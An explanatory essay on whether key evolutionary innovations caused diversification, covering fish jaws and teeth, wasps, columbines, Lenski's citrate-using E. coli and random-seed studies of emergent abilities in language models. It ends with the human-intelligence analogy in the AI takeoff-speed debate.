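The jaws might still have changed how labrids feed and what their heads look like, without increasing the number of species. In *The Impact of Organismal Innovation on Functional and Ecological Diversification*, Wainwright and Price tested five labrid feeding innovations for such effects, using eight measurements of the feeding apparatus in 125 species. One innovation is the split lower lip of cleaner wrasses, which lets them lay their teeth almost flat against another fish and pick off parasites. More than half of the analyses favoured models in which the innovation had no effect on the later evolution of the measured trait. The rate of change clearly increased only in the two largest groups, the parrotfishes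 and a younger branch of them with an extra joint in the lower jaw. The increase across parrotfishes was again due to the younger branch, because without it their mouth jaws evolved more slowly than those of other labrids.

Several of the groups were so small that the tests could have missed an effect. But Wainwright and Price also give a reason to expect many innovations not to increase diversity. Natural selection favours a split lip because it helps a fish feed today, regardless of whether it leaves room for further variation. An innovation can even keep a lineage from taking up other ways of life. Strong throat jaws narrow the passage to the gullet, and lineages that have them take up fish-eating less often than other spiny-finned fishes.

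### Teeth with several points

Throat jaws of this kind evolved only a few times, so a single unusual branch can decide the result. Teeth with two or more points have evolved much more often. In *Evolutionary lability of a key innovation spurs rapid diversification*, Peoples, Burns and colleagues (2025) classified the teeth of 30,915 species of ray-finned fishes, the group that includes most living fishes, and reconstructed their history on an evolutionary tree of 11,508 species. They found at least 86 origins of these complex teeth and 110 returns to simple ones.

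Species with complex teeth had about twice the speciation rate of species with simple teeth (0.239 versus 0.122 per million years), but the difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.06 and 0.19 in two tests). Many simple-toothed fishes also speciate very quickly, and Peoples and colleagues acknowledge that their main test has little statistical power. The results therefore leave open whether complex teeth increase speciation.

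They found a clearer difference when they compared lineages by lability, their term for how readily teeth switch between simple and complex. Most fishes gain complex teeth at a rate of 0.00003 per lineage per million years. In a small set of lineages, with 433 living species in the tree, the rate is about 0.07, or one gain per lineage every 14 million years. These labile lineages speciated five times as fast as the rest.

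At least in the cichlids of the African lakes, a lineage that switches easily between simple and complex teeth could plausibly split along differences in both diet and depth. Complex teeth suit fishes that feed on algae in the shallows, while some specialised fish-eaters have gone back to simple teeth. Many cichlids in Lakes Malawi and Victoria have complex teeth when young and gradually replace them with simple ones, so a change in the timing of growth might be enough to alter the adult's teeth.

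Frequent speciation could also cause frequent changes in teeth. If teeth tend to change when one species splits into two, as Peoples and colleagues think likely, a lineage that splits often for some other reason will also switch its teeth often. Also, more than half of the labile lineages are cichlids, so the 433 species provide far fewer than 433 independent cases. A further analysis within African cichlids partly answers this objection about independence. More labile lineages still speciated 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast after the analysis allowed for hidden traits. Complex teeth by themselves again had no detectable effect on speciation, although lineages that had them changed their diet about three times as often.

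In Lake Tanganyika, complex teeth led to very different outcomes depending on which cichlids evolved them and when. Cichlids with simple teeth had already radiated there when relatives with complex teeth entered from the rivers, 5 to 7 million years ago. Peoples and Wainwright (2025), in *Multifaceted impacts of an innovation on dental diversity in an adaptive radiation*, reconstructed the diets of the lake's cichlids and found that plant-eating was absent at the start of the radiation and spread only as lineages with complex teeth increased. The newcomers settled along the rocky shores and gave rise to about 40 species. Complex teeth also evolved four times among cichlids already in the lake, each time in what is now a single species. Studying only the newcomers would suggest that complex teeth lead to many new species, but the other four origins count against that.

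### Wasps, ants and bees

*Key innovations and the diversification of Hymenoptera* tested four traits on a tree of 765 species: the wasp waist, the stinger, parasitoidism and a return to eating plants. The researchers found no sign of an immediate effect from the wasp waist.

A parasitoid is an insect that completes its development by feeding on a single host. About 70% of described hymenopterans live this way, so the habit is an obvious candidate for a key innovation. It arose once, about 234 million years ago, but the evolutionary tree shows no acceleration in diversification at that point, and the best-fitting model suggests a slight slowdown. There may have been too few hosts, since many of the insects that parasitoids now attack, such as flies and moths, diversified mostly within the last 150 million years.

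The stinger evolved from an egg-laying tube about 142 million years ago. In the best-fitting model, diversification did not depend on having a stinger. Diversification did accelerate among stinging insects, but nearly 20 million years later, and not in an early branch that includes the cuckoo wasps. Some members of that branch still lay eggs through the tube, and they lack a subdivision of the sting that may make it more precise. The stinger may have affected diversification only after these later modifications. Fast diversification among insects without stingers could also have hidden an effect.

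Only the return to plant-feeding was clearly linked to faster diversification. Bees evolved from meat-eating ancestors and now collect pollen, while gall wasps make plants grow swellings in which their larvae feed. Diversification sped up several times within or close to groups that made this change. Bees outside one early family, the melittids, diversified at a net rate of about 0.15 per million years, compared with a background rate of 0.05 to 0.06. Plant-feeding returned more than once, so the pattern is less likely to be a coincidence on a single branch.

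But eating plants cannot be enough to cause rapid diversification. Sawflies and their relatives have eaten plants since the order began and have fewer than 8,000 described species, compared with almost 145,000 in the wasp-waisted group. The researchers suggest that bees and gall wasps did better because they inherited the habit of supplying each larva with food and shelter from their parasitoid ancestors. If so, parasitoidism was an example of potentiation, since it prepared the way for a later success without causing one at the time. The pattern has exceptions. Melittid bees and pollen wasps eat plants but have few species, and ants have many species but show no acceleration in diversification.

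### Columbine spurs and lizard toepads

Columbines are one of the best cases for a key innovation. Their petals have hollow spurs that hold nectar and are about 1 to 16 centimetres long. Typically, bees pollinate the species with short, curved spurs, hummingbirds pollinate many of those with medium-length spurs, and hawk moths pollinate those with the longest. Plants that attract different pollinators rarely exchange pollen, so a change in the spur can help separate populations. *Comparative transcriptomics of early petal development across four diverse species of Aquilegia* estimates that the spurs originated 5 to 7 million years ago and reports that about 70 species have evolved since. Starting from one species, that requires an average net diversification rate of 0.6 to 0.85 per million years, at least seven times the background rate for wrasses and parrotfishes.

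*Detecting the Historical Signature of Key Innovations Using Stochastic Models* (Ree 2005) tested whether lineages with spurs split after shorter intervals. A lineage that splits at a rate of 0.2 per million years goes five million years between splits on average, and one that splits at 0.8 goes 1.25 million. The test uses the timing of each split as well as the final number of species, so it can be used for recent innovations, where comparing clade sizes works poorly. It supported the role of spurs much more strongly than earlier tests had.

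Still, better timing cannot separate the effect of spurs from that of whatever else changed in the ancestor of all columbines. One Chinese species has lost its spurs and is pollinated mainly by flies, but a single loss is little evidence. Comparisons with other plants are more useful. *Floral KNOX Expression Supports Parallel Evolution of Nectar Spurs in Snapdragon Relatives* reports spurs in 23 plant families and cites several studies that connect them with faster diversification. In the orchid genus *Angraecum*, long spurs attract specific pollinators and make pollination more efficient, but *Diversification of Angraecum (Orchidaceae, Vandeae) in Madagascar* found no clear difference in speciation rate between spur lengths. That result concerns only spur length, so it doesn't rule out an effect of having spurs.

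Adhesive toepads, which let geckos and anoles cling to smooth surfaces, have done well on a different kind of test. Miller and Stroud (2022), in *Novel tests of the key innovation hypothesis*, asked whether the pads help lizards enter the trees and stay there, which is closer to the original, ecological meaning of a key innovation. Using an evolutionary tree of 2,692 species, they found that tree-living evolved more than 100 times, while toepads arose in three major groups. The pads tended to evolve in lineages that already lived in trees, and those lineages rarely lost them while they stayed there. Lizards without pads left the trees more readily, and ground-living lizards with pads moved into the trees at a high rate.

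Evidence suggests that toepads make it easier for lizard lineages to move into trees and stay there. Toepads aren't necessary for living in trees, since most lineages that moved there did so without them. They may also restrict how lizards move, because African geckos that have lost their pads move in more varied ways than relatives that kept them.

### Why success can come late

Grasses are more than 66 million years old. In 2005 the palaeobotanist Vandana Prasad and colleagues reported traces of them in fossilised dinosaur dung from India. But grasses did not dominate large landscapes until tens of millions of years later. Even a detailed study of the grass plant 40 million years ago would have given a biologist no reason to predict the savannah. The traits that define grasses were necessary for grasslands but cannot explain when they spread, so biologists look to later changes such as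 drier climates, fire and grazing animals. Some grasses also evolved a more efficient form of photosynthesis, known as C₄, and they too diversified only after a delay.

Erwin's 2026 book, *The Origins of the New*, calls the origin of a new feature a novelty and reserves "innovation" for the later stage, when the novelty succeeds and changes the living world around it. Economists similarly distinguish an invention from its spread through a market. The usual phrase "key innovation" merges the two stages, which makes it easy to assume that whatever produced the novelty also produced the success. In the grasses, the two stages may have had different causes, more than 20 million years apart. Researchers still have to decide how much success counts as an innovation, and they can do so only afterwards.

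The palaeontologist David Jablonski reviews such lags in *Approaches to Macroevolution*. The fossil record shows, for example, that warm-blooded animals and animals in partnership with bacteria that make food from chemicals took a long time to become diverse or dominant, even though both traits should have helped them immediately.

Some apparent lags are artefacts of steady exponential growth. A clade that starts with one species and grows at a constant net rate of 0.1 per million years has about 7 species after 20 million years, 55 after 40 million and 403 after 60 million. It gains almost 350 of its species in the last third of its history although its rate has not changed, so the late burst needs no separate cause. Gaps in the fossil record can also make a delay look longer or shorter than it was.

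Other lags are real, and can arise because an innovation was incomplete. The most conspicuous trait may be only one of several changes needed, and have no large effect until a later, less noticeable one. In that case, Jablonski expects the successful clade, like mammals, to have close relatives that share most of its traits but contain few species. A lineage may also have to wait for an opportunity, such as a mass extinction that removes its competitors or a climate change that expands its habitat. He suspects that large radiations often, perhaps almost always, need both a suitable set of traits and a change in outside conditions.

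### Several causes in sequence

In 2015 the plant biologists Michael Donoghue and Michael Sanderson proposed an alternative to the single key innovation. They use "synnovation" for a set of traits that have an effect together, and "confluence" for a sequence in which traits combine with outside changes, such as a shift in climate or migration to a new region. The parts of a confluence can arrive millions of years apart.

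Biologists have proposed several traits of bromeliads, the pineapple family, as key innovations. The family has more than 3,500 species, many of which grow on tree branches without soil. Many bromeliads use CAM photosynthesis, in which a plant takes in carbon dioxide at night, when it loses less water. Some have overlapping leaf bases that form a tank for rainwater and debris, from which the plant absorbs water and nutrients through hairs on its leaves.

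These traits did not all evolve at once. The family began as ground plants on moist, infertile soils in northern South America, and its modern lineages entered drier regions from about 15 million years ago, after the northern Andes had risen. *The genome of Aechmea fasciata provides insights into the evolution of tank* dates the origin of CAM photosynthesis in the group that includes the pineapple to about 10.7 million years ago, in the Andes or central Chile. Tanks and life on branches evolved in that group about 5 million years later, in the Atlantic Forest region of Brazil. A tank is useful to a plant on a branch only if rain fills it often enough, so the move to a wet forest may have mattered as much as the tank.

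Testing one trait at a time can be misleading when two traits raise the speciation rate only in combination. Suppose that lineages with both CAM and tanks speciate at a rate of 0.3, and all others at 0.1. If half of the tank lineages also have CAM, the average rate for tank lineages is 0.2. A biologist who compared plants with and without tanks would conclude that tanks double the rate, although tanks alone have no effect. Someone who tested only CAM could make the same mistake.

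Confluence is easy to propose but hard to refute. Every additional trait or change of climate makes a history more nearly unique, and there is nothing to compare a unique history with. Bromeliads allow a test because tanks and CAM each evolved several times in the family. Biologists can look for lineages that have only one of the two traits and check whether the combination has a larger effect than the traits have separately.

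### How many changes make up flight?

Bird flight depended on many changes, though it is usually treated as a single innovation. Peoples and Wainwright mention major modifications of the limbs and breastbone. Other changes, such as feathers, came long before birds. *Archaeopteryx*, which lived about 150 million years ago and is often called the first bird, had feathered wings but also teeth, a long bony tail and no bony keel on its breastbone to anchor large flight muscles. Later birds evolved the keel, a short, fused tail, and a tendon that raises the wing by passing over the shoulder like a rope over a pulley.

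The date when flight evolved depends on which of these changes is meant, and so does the lag before the radiation of modern birds. Even all of the changes together were not enough for lasting success. The enantiornithines, the most diverse birds of the Cretaceous, had keeled breastbones and could fly, but they died out in the mass extinction 66 million years ago.

Insect flight also had more than one stage. The Hymenoptera study notes that insects became much more diverse only after some evolved the ability to fold their wings back over the body. This ability, which is much less famous than wings themselves, may have let insects fly and still get into narrow spaces.

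Better evolutionary trees can sometimes show that traits that seemed to evolve together evolved one after another. Donoghue (2005), in *Key innovations, convergence, and success*, describes an example from plants. Several traits once seemed to have changed at the same point, but the groups that lacked them turned out to be a series of separate branches. Some of those branches had split off after one trait appeared and before the next, which revealed the order of the changes.

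### Common errors of attribution

Five errors recur in these cases.

- Picking only winners: A biologist studies a trait where it preceded a radiation and overlooks the places where it did not. In Lake Tanganyika, this would mean counting the 40 species descended from the river cichlids and ignoring the four other origins of complex teeth.
- Treating a bundle as one trait: A single name covers changes that happened at different times. The sting first evolved about 20 million years before the acceleration among stinging insects, and its parts kept changing in between.
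- Misdating: A recent burst gets attached to an older and more famous trait. The throat jaws of wrasses received credit for species that arose in an acceleration 30 million years later.
- Ignoring co-causes: One necessary condition gets credit for the effect of several, as when the success of bromeliads is put down to their tanks without the wet forest that fills them.
- Resting on a single origin: Anything else that changed on the same branch explains the radiation equally well. This weakens the case for colour in *Scarus* and *Chlorurus*, and it is also the main reason for caution about the spurs of columbines.

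## What happens when the same history is run again?

When researchers can rerun the history that led to a single origin, they have more than one case to study. Nobody can do this for columbines or birds, but microbiologists can freeze bacteria and restart a population from an earlier point, and AI researchers can train the same neural network many times. In both fields, some events that look like a fixed threshold when seen once have turned out to depend heavily on chance, and their odds had shifted earlier and less visibly.

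### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, identical apart from a harmless marker. Each day, researchers move 1% of each population into a fresh flask, where it multiplies a hundredfold over six or seven generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can revive later.

The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose. Their flasks also contain about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, left over from a recipe that microbiologists devised around 1950 for another purpose. *E. coli* can break down citrate inside the cell but cannot import it when oxygen is present, a trait so reliable that biologists use it to identify the species. The citrate was therefore a large supply of food for any cell that evolved a way to import it.

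For more than 30,000 generations none did, although each population went through billions of mutations, enough to try most single-letter changes to its DNA many times. In 2003, one flask turned cloudy with bacteria. The researchers suspected contamination and restarted the population from a frozen sample, but within three weeks the new culture was cloudy too. Genetic markers confirmed that the bacteria descended from Lenski's own strain.

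Bacteria that could use citrate were present before the culture turned cloudy. They first appear in the frozen samples at generation 31,500, as 0.5% of the population. They reached 19% by generation 32,500, then fell to about 1% at generation 33,000, just before they took over. The earliest ones hardly grew on citrate, and rivals that used glucose better probably came close to eliminating them.

### Restarting from frozen ancestors

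In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested two explanations for the long wait. Citrate use might need one extremely rare mutation that was equally unlikely at any time, or earlier mutations in this population might have raised the odds of evolving it. If the first explanation were right, samples from every generation should evolve the trait equally often when restarted, whereas later samples should do so more often if the second were right.

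They ran three sets of replays. The last column gives the probability of results at least this skewed towards later samples if every generation had the same chance.

| Conditions | Cultures | Evolved citrate use | Generations of the samples that did | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers, as in the original experiment, for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | 30,500 to 32,500 | 0.009 |
| Plates with citrate as the only food, 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000 to 32,500 | 0.0007 |
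| The same, with more cells, 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 to 32,000 | 0.08 |

None of the 852 cultures from before generation 20,000 evolved the trait, compared with 17 of the 2,360 from generation 20,000 onward. The largest experiment is weak evidence by itself because two of its eight successes came from generation 20,000. But combining all three experiments gives a *P* value below 0.0001, so the odds of evolving the trait had almost certainly risen.

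Even after the earlier mutations, the odds of evolving citrate use remained low. In a further test of seven samples that had already produced citrate users, the trait appeared about once in 1.5 trillion cell divisions, whereas a typical change to a single DNA letter occurs about once in two billion. For the original ancestor, Blount, Borland and Lenski could establish only that the rate was below one in 2.8 trillion. The earlier mutations therefore seem to have at least doubled the odds, but the data cannot distinguish a factor of two from a factor of two thousand. An unrelated mutation occurred equally often in the later bacteria and the ancestor, so the later bacteria were not simply more prone to mutation.

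### Potentiation, appearance and refinement

*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) used genome sequences to reconstruct what had happened. At least three lineages had coexisted in the flask for more than 10,000 generations. In one, a stretch of DNA was copied next to itself, which put the gene for a citrate transporter beside a genetic switch that is active in oxygen. The transporter gene was old, and the bacteria already used it when oxygen was absent.

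Lenski's group divides the history into three stages. Potentiation made the new trait more likely, actualization was its first appearance, and refinement made it useful. The transporter swaps citrate for succinate, a smaller molecule, so a cell gains six carbon atoms and loses four. A later mutation turned on a second transporter that brings the succinate back into the cell. Citrate then became a rich source of food, and the population grew to several times its former size. A small minority of bacteria unable to use citrate survived alongside the new type because they competed better for glucose.

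*Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* reports that strains engineered with only the transporter duplication and the succinate mutation can use citrate fully, so the finished trait doesn't require the earlier mutations. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* gives the Lenski group's later explanation of what those mutations contributed. The lineage had adapted to feed on acetate released by other cells, which seems to have altered its metabolism so that importing citrate became slightly beneficial instead of harmful. Mutations with large benefits had also become rarer, so a weak citrate user was less likely to be outcompeted by a rival that had just become much better at using glucose.

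The bacteria were still not well suited to the new food even after refinement. In *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020) let citrate users evolve for another 2,500 generations, some with citrate as their only food. The bacteria adapted quickly, but many cells died and some populations appeared to become less fit.

### The same trait within weeks

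Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, suspected that Lenski's procedure had caused the long wait. In his flasks, cells that cannot use citrate still grow on the fresh glucose they receive every day. The researchers instead gave some cultures only citrate. They gave others a little glucose or glycerol as well, but transferred them to fresh medium once a week instead of once a day, so the bacteria spent most of their time with no food except citrate.

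The experiments produced 46 independent citrate users, some after as few as 12 generations. All four sequenced genomes had extra copies of the transporter gene, and those of the strong citrate users also had a new switch in front of it, much as in Lenski's flask. Strains without the transporter gene never evolved the ability to use citrate.

Comparing 12 generations with more than 30,000 exaggerates the difference, because starving bacteria rarely divide. Two weekly transfers count as 12 generations, while Lenski's bacteria go through more than 90 in the same two weeks. The gap is still large in calendar time, at a few weeks compared with 15 years.

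The most informative cultures used Lenski's ancestral strain and his concentration of citrate. Six of 12 flasks evolved citrate use within nine weeks, so the strain did not need tens of thousands of generations of preparation. But these mutants were weak citrate users, like the first ones in Lenski's flask, and five of the six came from flasks with glycerol, which his experiment did not use. Citrate as the only food had not been enough in his group's tests either, where Blount, Borland and Lenski put a total of 490 cultures of the ancestor on citrate plates and found no mutants. The weekly supply of glycerol or glucose may have made citrate use more likely to evolve by letting cells keep dividing.

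Van Hofwegen and colleagues think that cells with extra copies of the transporter gene arose repeatedly in Lenski's flasks but disappeared. Extra copies are common and easily lost. They would have helped the cell for only a few hours each day, after the glucose ran out, and burdened it the rest of the time. Lenski's strain also has a defect that keeps the succinate transporter switched off. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, predict that if the experiment had used *E. coli* K-12, a common laboratory strain without this defect, the bacteria in all twelve flasks would probably have evolved the trait rapidly.

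Nobody has observed these lost mutants. Blount, Borland and Lenski tested more than 3,500 bacterial colonies from the other eleven populations and found no citrate users, although their search could easily have missed short-lived ones.

Minnich and Hovde also argue that the trait was probable enough to appear without potentiation. They put the chance of activating the citrate transporter at about 1 in 10⁵ and the chance of the succinate mutation at about 1 in 10⁹, and multiply them to get 1 in 10¹⁴. They estimate that Lenski's experiment had produced close to 10¹⁴ cells by the time the trait appeared. But multiplying the two probabilities assumes that both mutations happened at once in a single cell, whereas weak citrate users existed for well over a thousand generations before strong ones took over. The calculation also gives the same odds at every point in the experiment, so it cannot explain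 why later samples evolved the trait more often.

### Rare in itself, or rare under those conditions?

Minnich and Hovde report that Lenski and others regard the fast experiments as irrelevant to how citrate use arose in the original flasks. This is partly right. The strain's defect, the glucose and the daily transfers were the same at generation 5,000 as at generation 32,000, so they can't explain why citrate use became more likely to evolve. Something in the bacteria must have changed, but that change mattered because of the conditions. If importing citrate harmed the ancestor in a flask that received fresh glucose every day, then either its metabolism or the conditions in the flask had to change before it could benefit from citrate.

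Part of the dispute is about the word "contingency". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out that biologists use it both for an event that is unlikely and for an event that depends on an earlier one. Van Hofwegen and colleagues showed that the evolution of citrate use is not always unlikely, which is compatible with Blount, Borland and Lenski's finding that it depended on earlier events in their experiment.

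In *The White-Knight Hypothesis, or Does the Environment Limit Innovations?* (2017), the evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner proposed a more general way to classify what holds an innovation back. An innovation is mutation-limited if the organism lacks a trait it could already use, and environment-limited if it has the trait but lives where the trait is useless. As an example of the second kind, bacteria from 5,000-year-old permafrost can live on a partly synthetic antibiotic that did not exist when they froze.

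Wagner's model compares the foods an organism can live on with those its environment contains. Suppose there are 100 possible foods, a bacterium can use 20 of them, and its environment contains 10, of which it can use 5. New mutations could let it use the other 5 foods in its environment. Its ability to use the 15 foods that its environment lacks is latent, and becomes useful only if the environment changes. The same organism can therefore be limited both by the mutations it lacks and by its environment. Wagner sees a parallel in technology. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on small figures long before Europeans arrived, but they had no large draught animals to pull carts.

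Wagner cites the citrate experiment as a case of mutation limitation, which it is by his definition, because the citrate was there from the first day. But if Van Hofwegen and colleagues are right, the flasks had both the food and the first mutations, and lacked conditions in which a weak ability to use citrate gave an advantage. Wagner's model leaves this possibility out because, for simplicity, it includes only whether an organism can survive on a food, not how much it gains from doing so.

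A forecast of when the trait will appear depends on whether a mutation or the conditions are the limit. More cells and more time should eventually produce the trait if it needs a mutation, but if the conditions are the limit, it could appear as soon as someone changes the feeding schedule.

### Do abilities appear suddenly in larger models?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and its average prediction error falls smoothly as the model gets larger. In 2022 the AI researcher Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which performance seemed to jump instead. Models across a range of sizes scored at or near the level of guessing, and beyond some size the scores rose steeply. The researchers called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. If such jumps are real, tests on small models may not show what a larger one will do.

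Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the task. Take a problem with ten steps that counts as solved only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability *p*¹⁰. Suppose *p* rises by ten percentage points with each increase in model size.

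| Model size | Chance of getting one step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of solving the whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 9 | 34.9% |

The third column rises in a straight line, while the last stays near zero and then rises steeply. The slope of *p*¹⁰ is 10*p*⁹, so a small gain in per-step accuracy raises the final score about 200 times as much at 90% as at 50%. On a test of 200 such problems, the smallest model would probably solve none and appear to lack the ability, even though it gets half the steps right.

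Forecasters have good reason to measure partial credit, because it would have revealed the steady progress. But the results in the last column are also real. Someone who needs a complete proof or a working program gets little from a model that completes seven steps out of ten, so usefulness can jump even when the underlying skill does not.

The objection also doesn't explain every case. If scoring alone explained the jump, a score that changes gradually with the model's predictions should always remove it.

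### The same network with different random seeds

Training a neural network involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines the network's initial settings and often the order of its training data. Most studies of how ability changes with size train one network at each size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from chance.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks with hundreds of random seeds. For one task, they trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some networks adding the longer numbers well and others mostly failing. Networks in the two groups had the same design and training data.

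As the networks grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Suppose the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 45%, 60% and 90%. The chance rises by only 15 percentage points between the third and fourth sizes, and nearly half of the networks of the third size can already do the task. But if a researcher trains one network at each size, the most likely outcome is three failures followed by two successes, and the researcher may conclude that the ability requires the fourth size. In a second task, counting, Zhao and colleagues found that some seeds gave a nearly straight line across sizes and others a sudden jump.

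They did find a real threshold, but at a smaller size than the visible jump. When they varied the number of layers, no network with fewer than three succeeded at the longer additions. At three layers some runs suddenly did well, but success became the most common result only in larger networks. A forecaster who looked only at typical networks would have placed the threshold at too large a size.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the two groups. They replaced accuracy with the network's error on the worst-predicted symbol of each answer, a measure that changes smoothly as predictions improve. The two groups remained, so the scoring cannot explain the whole effect on this task.

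Repeating the full training of a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers used two existing models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They erased parts of the models' final layers and retrained them with 80 random seeds for each mixture of data. They then tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. When such questions made up 10% of the training data, the smaller model's scores split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. The larger model consistently scored at least about 25% on the same mixture.

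A score near zero in this experiment meant that the model failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the runs differed mostly in whether the model relearned how to respond to a question, rather than in whether it knew the answer. The experiment shows that a single ability can reappear in some runs and not in others, but it does not rerun a language model's history from the beginning, because the models kept most of what they had learned in their original training.

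### Watching an ability arrive

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, did use models trained from scratch. It studied Pythia, a family of open language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Pythia comes with copies saved throughout training, called checkpoints, which serve much the same purpose as Lenski's frozen samples.

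In one task, the model saw the digits from 1 to 9, followed by the digits from 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds. In the plotted run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints late in training are 1,000 steps apart, so the jump could have taken up to 1,000 steps.

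Baherwani and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside the models. These models contain many attention heads, components that determine which earlier words influence the next prediction. At the time of the jump, several heads switched from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the relevant digits. The researchers copied the new attention patterns into the checkpoint from just before the jump, which could not yet do the task. Copying the patterns for about 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance.

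Van Hofwegen and colleagues similarly used a virus to carry DNA from a citrate-using strain into ordinary *E. coli*, which then grew on citrate. Both transplants are stronger evidence of cause than timing alone, because the researchers changed one thing and observed the result. The transplants show that the final change was enough in a recipient that already had everything else it needed. A checkpoint from just before the jump has already been through most of the relevant training, so a transplant into it cannot show how much of that training was necessary.

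Baherwani and colleagues also built an artificial task in which each of 16 outputs depended on three of 16 inputs. The network's error fell in sudden steps, and the one they examined closely happened when the network found the right inputs for one output. Networks trained with different random seeds learned the outputs in different orders. When the researchers biased the network's attention towards the right inputs, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once, which indicates that finding those inputs had caused the delay.

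If a language model learns thousands of small skills, each in a sudden step of this kind and at its own random time, its average error over all of them will fall gradually. A smooth average therefore does not guarantee that any particular ability will arrive gradually.

### What a rerun can establish

Reruns can show how often an outcome recurs, but a small number of them gives only a rough estimate. One success in Lenski's twelve flasks is compatible with a true chance per flask anywhere from well under 1% to nearly 40%. Ten successes from ten seeds are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. A single large model's failure at a task is weak evidence that models of its size cannot learn it.

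The starting point of a rerun also affects what it can reveal. Lenski's twelve flasks measure the role of luck, as does training a model from the beginning with a new seed. Blount, Borland and Lenski detected potentiation by restarting one history from successive points, which can show when the odds changed. The equivalent test for a language model would restart training from many checkpoints, with several new seeds at each, and measure how often the ability appears. It could detect an earlier change that made the ability more likely without affecting the score.

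Neither kind of experiment reruns the larger events that people usually mean by a key innovation or an AI breakthrough. Citrate use led to a bigger population and two types of bacteria coexisting in one flask. The citrate users did not have to spread across continents, survive a mass extinction or compete with other species for food. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) calls citrate use a key innovation, partly because the citrate users later diversified. The experiment can support that label in the older, ecological sense, but it does little to explain why 11,000 species of bird descend from one feathered ancestor.

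The networks in the seed studies are tiny by the standards of 2026, and the tasks are simple. Companies rarely have reason to train their largest models repeatedly from scratch just to measure luck, so each of those models is again close to a single case. Changing the seed also leaves the network's design, the data and the hardware unchanged, and claims about AI breakthroughs are usually about one of these. Rerunning the field would mean giving many separate groups of researchers the same starting knowledge and seeing how often, and how soon, they arrived at the same methods.

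## Was human intelligence a key innovation?

Human intelligence does not qualify as a key innovation under the rate definition, although writers on AI takeoff cite it more than any other evolutionary case. The human line has one living species, while its sister clade has two, the chimpanzee and the bonobo. Hominins, the species on the human side of the split, did diversify for a time. In *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, Key (2026) counts up to 15 kinds that overlapped in time with the Oldowan, an early style of stone tool, but all of them are extinct.

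Human intelligence is one of the clearest examples of a key innovation under the older, ecological definition, because it let a single primate species live in almost every habitat on land. The takeoff debate is about the further question of whether a small change in the brain abruptly produced this new way of life.

### A small change with a large effect

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split 5 to 7 million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky noted that human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, but he thought most of the difference in ability came from better algorithms for processing information. He reasoned that if size alone had been enough, the path from small-brained early hominins to humans would have been much shorter.

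Yudkowsky developed the argument in 2021, in written comments on Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*. Natural selection adds only a modest number of genes in a few million years, and the genes that chimpanzees already had were suited to chimpanzee life. Yet humans can do chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, which their ancestors never practised, so selection cannot have adapted them to each one separately. He concludes that some small addition to an ape's brain must generalise very widely, and that AI developers could come across something similar.

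On this view, a precursor can have nearly all the parts of a powerful system and still achieve very little. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. Similarly, the last AI system before a breakthrough might have almost every necessary component but have had little effect on the economy. In that case, Christiano's four-year doubling of world output need not come first.

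Other writers on AI use a different version of the argument, in which a human brain is little more than a chimpanzee brain enlarged three or four times. That version is a reason to watch for increases in compute, whereas Yudkowsky's is a reason to watch for new methods. His reason for favouring algorithms implies that they improved over millions of years, which makes a single small step less likely.

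### What natural selection was favouring

Christiano had answered the basic argument in 2018. Success as a chimpanzee depends little on making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so selection was not mainly favouring these abilities. He argued that a trait under direct selection tends to improve gradually, while other traits can change very quickly as side effects. AI developers choose designs for their usefulness, so usefulness should improve more smoothly in AI than it did in primates.

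The AI researcher Rohin Shah later illustrated the point with a student who spends years on physics and then takes up abstract algebra. The student already knows a lot of related mathematics, so their skill at algebra rises suddenly, while their skill at physics had grown gradually. A student who had worked on algebra from the start would have improved at it steadily.

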